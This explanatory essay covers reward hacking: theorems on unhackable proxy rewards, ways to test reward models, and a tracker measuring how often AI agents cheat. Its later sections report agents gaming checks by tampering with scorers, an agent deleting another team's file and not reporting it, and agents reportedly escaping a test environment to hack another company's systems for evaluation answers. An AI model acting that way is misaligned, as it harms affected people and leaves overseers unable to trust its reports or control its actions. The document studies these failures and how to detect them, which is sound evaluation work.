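Skalse and colleagues proved the theorem for any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it. The set of policies that are close to the best under the proxy meets this condition, and so does the set of policies that are almost deterministic. Considering only the policies in either set therefore does not make a proxy safe.

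A limit on KL divergence fails for the same reason if the starting policy gives every response some probability, because all policies close enough to the starting policy are within the limit. But the limit does cap how much expected reward can fall. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the starting policy can have an expected reward at most √(K/2) lower, which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and 0.71 at 1 nat. From 2 nats onward, the cap is at least 1, so it doesn't exclude any possible drop.

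### Limiting the set of policies

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into another reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Before the first pair reverses, it must tie, and the reward at that point is a proxy that contradicts none of the true rankings.

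*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found an exception to the original theorem, which it calls a minor oversight. The proof fails if all the policies lie on a single line, as two policies and a mixture of them do. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy either orders the policies as the true reward does, reverses that order or is constant.

A proxy can safely leave out part of the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally but gives nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Rewarding only the attic would make the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning the other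 two rooms, which the owner values more.

The first proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans the rooms it has chosen. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and the bedroom but breaks down one day in four, so it earns an average of 1.5 per day under both rewards. Another reliably cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which earns 2 under the true reward but only 1 under the proxy. The worse robot now scores higher under the proxy. A proxy that is safe for a limited set of policies can become unsafe as soon as the system does something outside that set, even by accident.

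Guarantees for language models or other large systems may cover very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repaired reward is unhackable for a set of just two policies, the best policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy. The proof does not cover the intermediate policies produced during training, so a developer who stops training early may end up with a policy outside the set.

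Simulated test environments have a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a simulator that doesn't rank a large set of policies exactly as the real environment does will almost always reverse the order of some pair. A useful and safe simulator may not exist even for a finite set of policies. The paper therefore looks for a weaker guarantee and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before the reversals might exceed a chosen tolerance.

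Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts policies that training would never find, and it treats tiny reversals the same as catastrophic ones. They suggest that future work could ignore small reversals or give more weight to those an optimizer is likely to encounter. In the meantime, they recommend using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting and validating each policy before deployment.

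### Is it enough to test the trained policy?

The main argument for testing the trained policy is that doing so catches faults that matter in use, including ones nobody thought to look for. In *RewardBench 2*, for example, only PPO training revealed the mismatched reward models.

If a policy trained on a reward model behaves well, that result applies only to the tested environment. Defenders of this kind of evaluation can reply that other methods have the same limitation. For example, EPIC missed the flaw in the Mirage reward under two of three coverage distributions, while training a policy on Mirage exposed it.

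The critics' best response is that a stronger optimizer can abruptly change a policy's behavior, even in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which, with better optimization, the HalfCheetah robot learned to cartwheel and performed so well that it broke the simulator. They also cite cases where the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A test with a weaker optimizer would have given little warning of either, so developers need to repeat the test whenever they optimize harder.

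**The judge used to evaluate a policy's behavior is also a proxy.** AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to find cheating in records of AI agents' work. AISI revised this monitor several times and checked it against known cases, but still treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating in its own analysis, but cautions that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

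Defenders can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting faults in a test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added shortcuts to coding tasks so that a program could detect when an agent used one. This makes the judge much more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent that invents another way to cheat could still escape detection.

**Averages can hide rare but serious harm.** *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. A single count can therefore combine very different kinds of harm. The percentages don't show how common each kind is, because nobody has verified the reports and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. According to The Decoder's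 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the harm from cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

Rare failures are also hard to find by sampling. If a policy completes 300 independent runs without a serious failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The best response is to report severe failures separately and search for them deliberately, for example by having people try to provoke them. A deliberate search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't show how often they happen in normal use.

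As critics say, a good result on an outcome test does not guarantee safety. But accuracy tests also use a limited sample and fallible labels, and reward distances require a true reward, which developers rarely have. The critics' objections are therefore better reasons to widen outcome tests than to replace them.

### A testing sequence

Since training a policy is expensive, a developer can start with cheaper tests and discard bad reward models along the way.

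| Test | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by category | Reward models that fail badly on a whole type of request | Errors on responses unlike those in the test |
| Several responses per prompt from the policy to be trained | Scores that hardly vary, and high scores for common failures | Failures that the policy rarely produces before training |
| Best-of-n at rising n | Overoptimization up to the largest n tested | Failures that become common only through training |
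| Small training run with an independent judge | Reward models that don't suit the policy or the optimizer | Failures that need longer training, and errors the judge shares |
| Tests in changed conditions | Dependence on the features that the developer changed | Changes that nobody thought to test |

Accuracy is most useful here for finding serious weaknesses. The developer can discard a reward model that scores compliance with dangerous requests above refusal, as UltraRM-13b did, but shouldn't use a difference of a point or two in accuracy to choose between two good ones.

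For the second test, the developer might use the starting policy to generate 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts. If the reward model gives them all nearly the same score, policy gradient training will be slow. The developer can also group the bad responses by type and check whether any type scores above average, as Luo and colleagues did with failed robot runs.

Best-of-n then shows what happens as optimization increases. The developer can generate 1,024 responses to each of 200 prompts and reuse them for smaller n. Testing n = 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 requires at most 1,000 judgments, because the judge grades only the selected responses. A fault that occurs in one response in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 responses and a 64% chance among 1,024. If the reward model overrates this fault, the judge's scores should start to fall as n grows.

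Developers still need a training run after testing with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning can make a rare response far more common than best-of-n can. The judge that grades the trained policy should share as little as possible with the reward model, including its training data and base model. If the proxy reward rises but the judge's score does not, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the reward model. If the proxy reward doesn't rise either, the optimizer may have failed, or the reward model's scores may vary too little to guide training. Grading several checkpoints helps distinguish a policy that never improved from one that improved and then got worse.

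Finally, the developer can change the prompts, give the agent different tools, train for longer or train a new policy from scratch. Each change tests a specific assumption. Moving the wall in PointMaze, for example, tested whether the learned rewards still worked when the route to the goal changed.

A failure at any stage is usually stronger evidence than a success, because one clear example is enough to show that a reward model has a serious fault, while a good result applies only to the policies, environments and optimizers tested.

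### Changing only the reward model

*EnGRICH* (October 2026) shows how to run the training test so that differences in the outcome can be traced to the reward model. The researchers trained four reward models from Gemma3-12B, each of which writes a critique of two responses before choosing one. One, Outcome-GRPO, learned only from whether its choices were correct. The other three also learned from human critiques, in different ways.

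The researchers then used each reward model to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, for 100 steps, keeping everything else the same. They tested the policies on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, on AlpacaEval 2 and on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard.

| Reward model | Average score on seven reward benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard creative writing |
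|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome-GRPO | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the best policy on all three tests, and the one with the lowest score produced the worst of the four trained policies. This suggests that benchmark scores may help predict policy quality, although four reward models are too few to establish a pattern. The paper reports only one policy for each reward model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

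Including the starting policy also showed that three of the four trained policies did worse on IFEval than the model had before training, even though all four improved on the other two tests. The three policies failed only four to seven more of IFEval's 541 prompts than the starting policy did, so the drops could be due to chance. Still, a developer who compared only the trained policies would have had no reason to check for lost abilities, and one who used only AlpacaEval 2 would have seen all four policies improve.

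The results also depend on how the researchers turned choices into rewards. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, and the reward model compared them in a tournament. The top response received a reward of 1, the bottom one 0, and the others evenly spaced values by rank. This gives all four reward models about the same spread of rewards, so the experiment compares how well they rank responses but doesn't test whether their scores would vary enough to train a policy directly.

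### Measuring how often agents cheat

Some tests measure a finished policy without examining its reward model. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

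The cheating test covers 20 models, and their results differ widely. The table combines the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with the figures in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
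| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

From these figures, a company can learn which agents are more likely to cheat on tasks like these, which it can't learn from any score for a reward model. But the rates don't reflect how serious the cheating was. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A harmless shortcut in another run would count just as much. So would an incident like the one in July 2026, when, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security evaluation.

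The tracker also doesn't show whether the reward caused the cheating. An agent might delete another team's file because training rewarded it for finishing quickly, because it misunderstood the instructions or because it never checked who was using the file. The models differ in size, training data and safety training as well as in their rewards, and developers generally don't publish the rewards. Even the gap between Google's two models, 8.0% and 62.8%, could have several causes.

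There is some evidence that rewards can have this effect. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. To find out whether a particular reward caused the cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios, researchers could train copies of one model with different rewards, as in *EnGRICH*, and test them all on the same scenarios. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would require less training, but would show only whether that stage as a whole increased cheating. Either test would require cooperation between Gray Swan, which keeps its test items private, and developers, who rarely release intermediate versions of their models.
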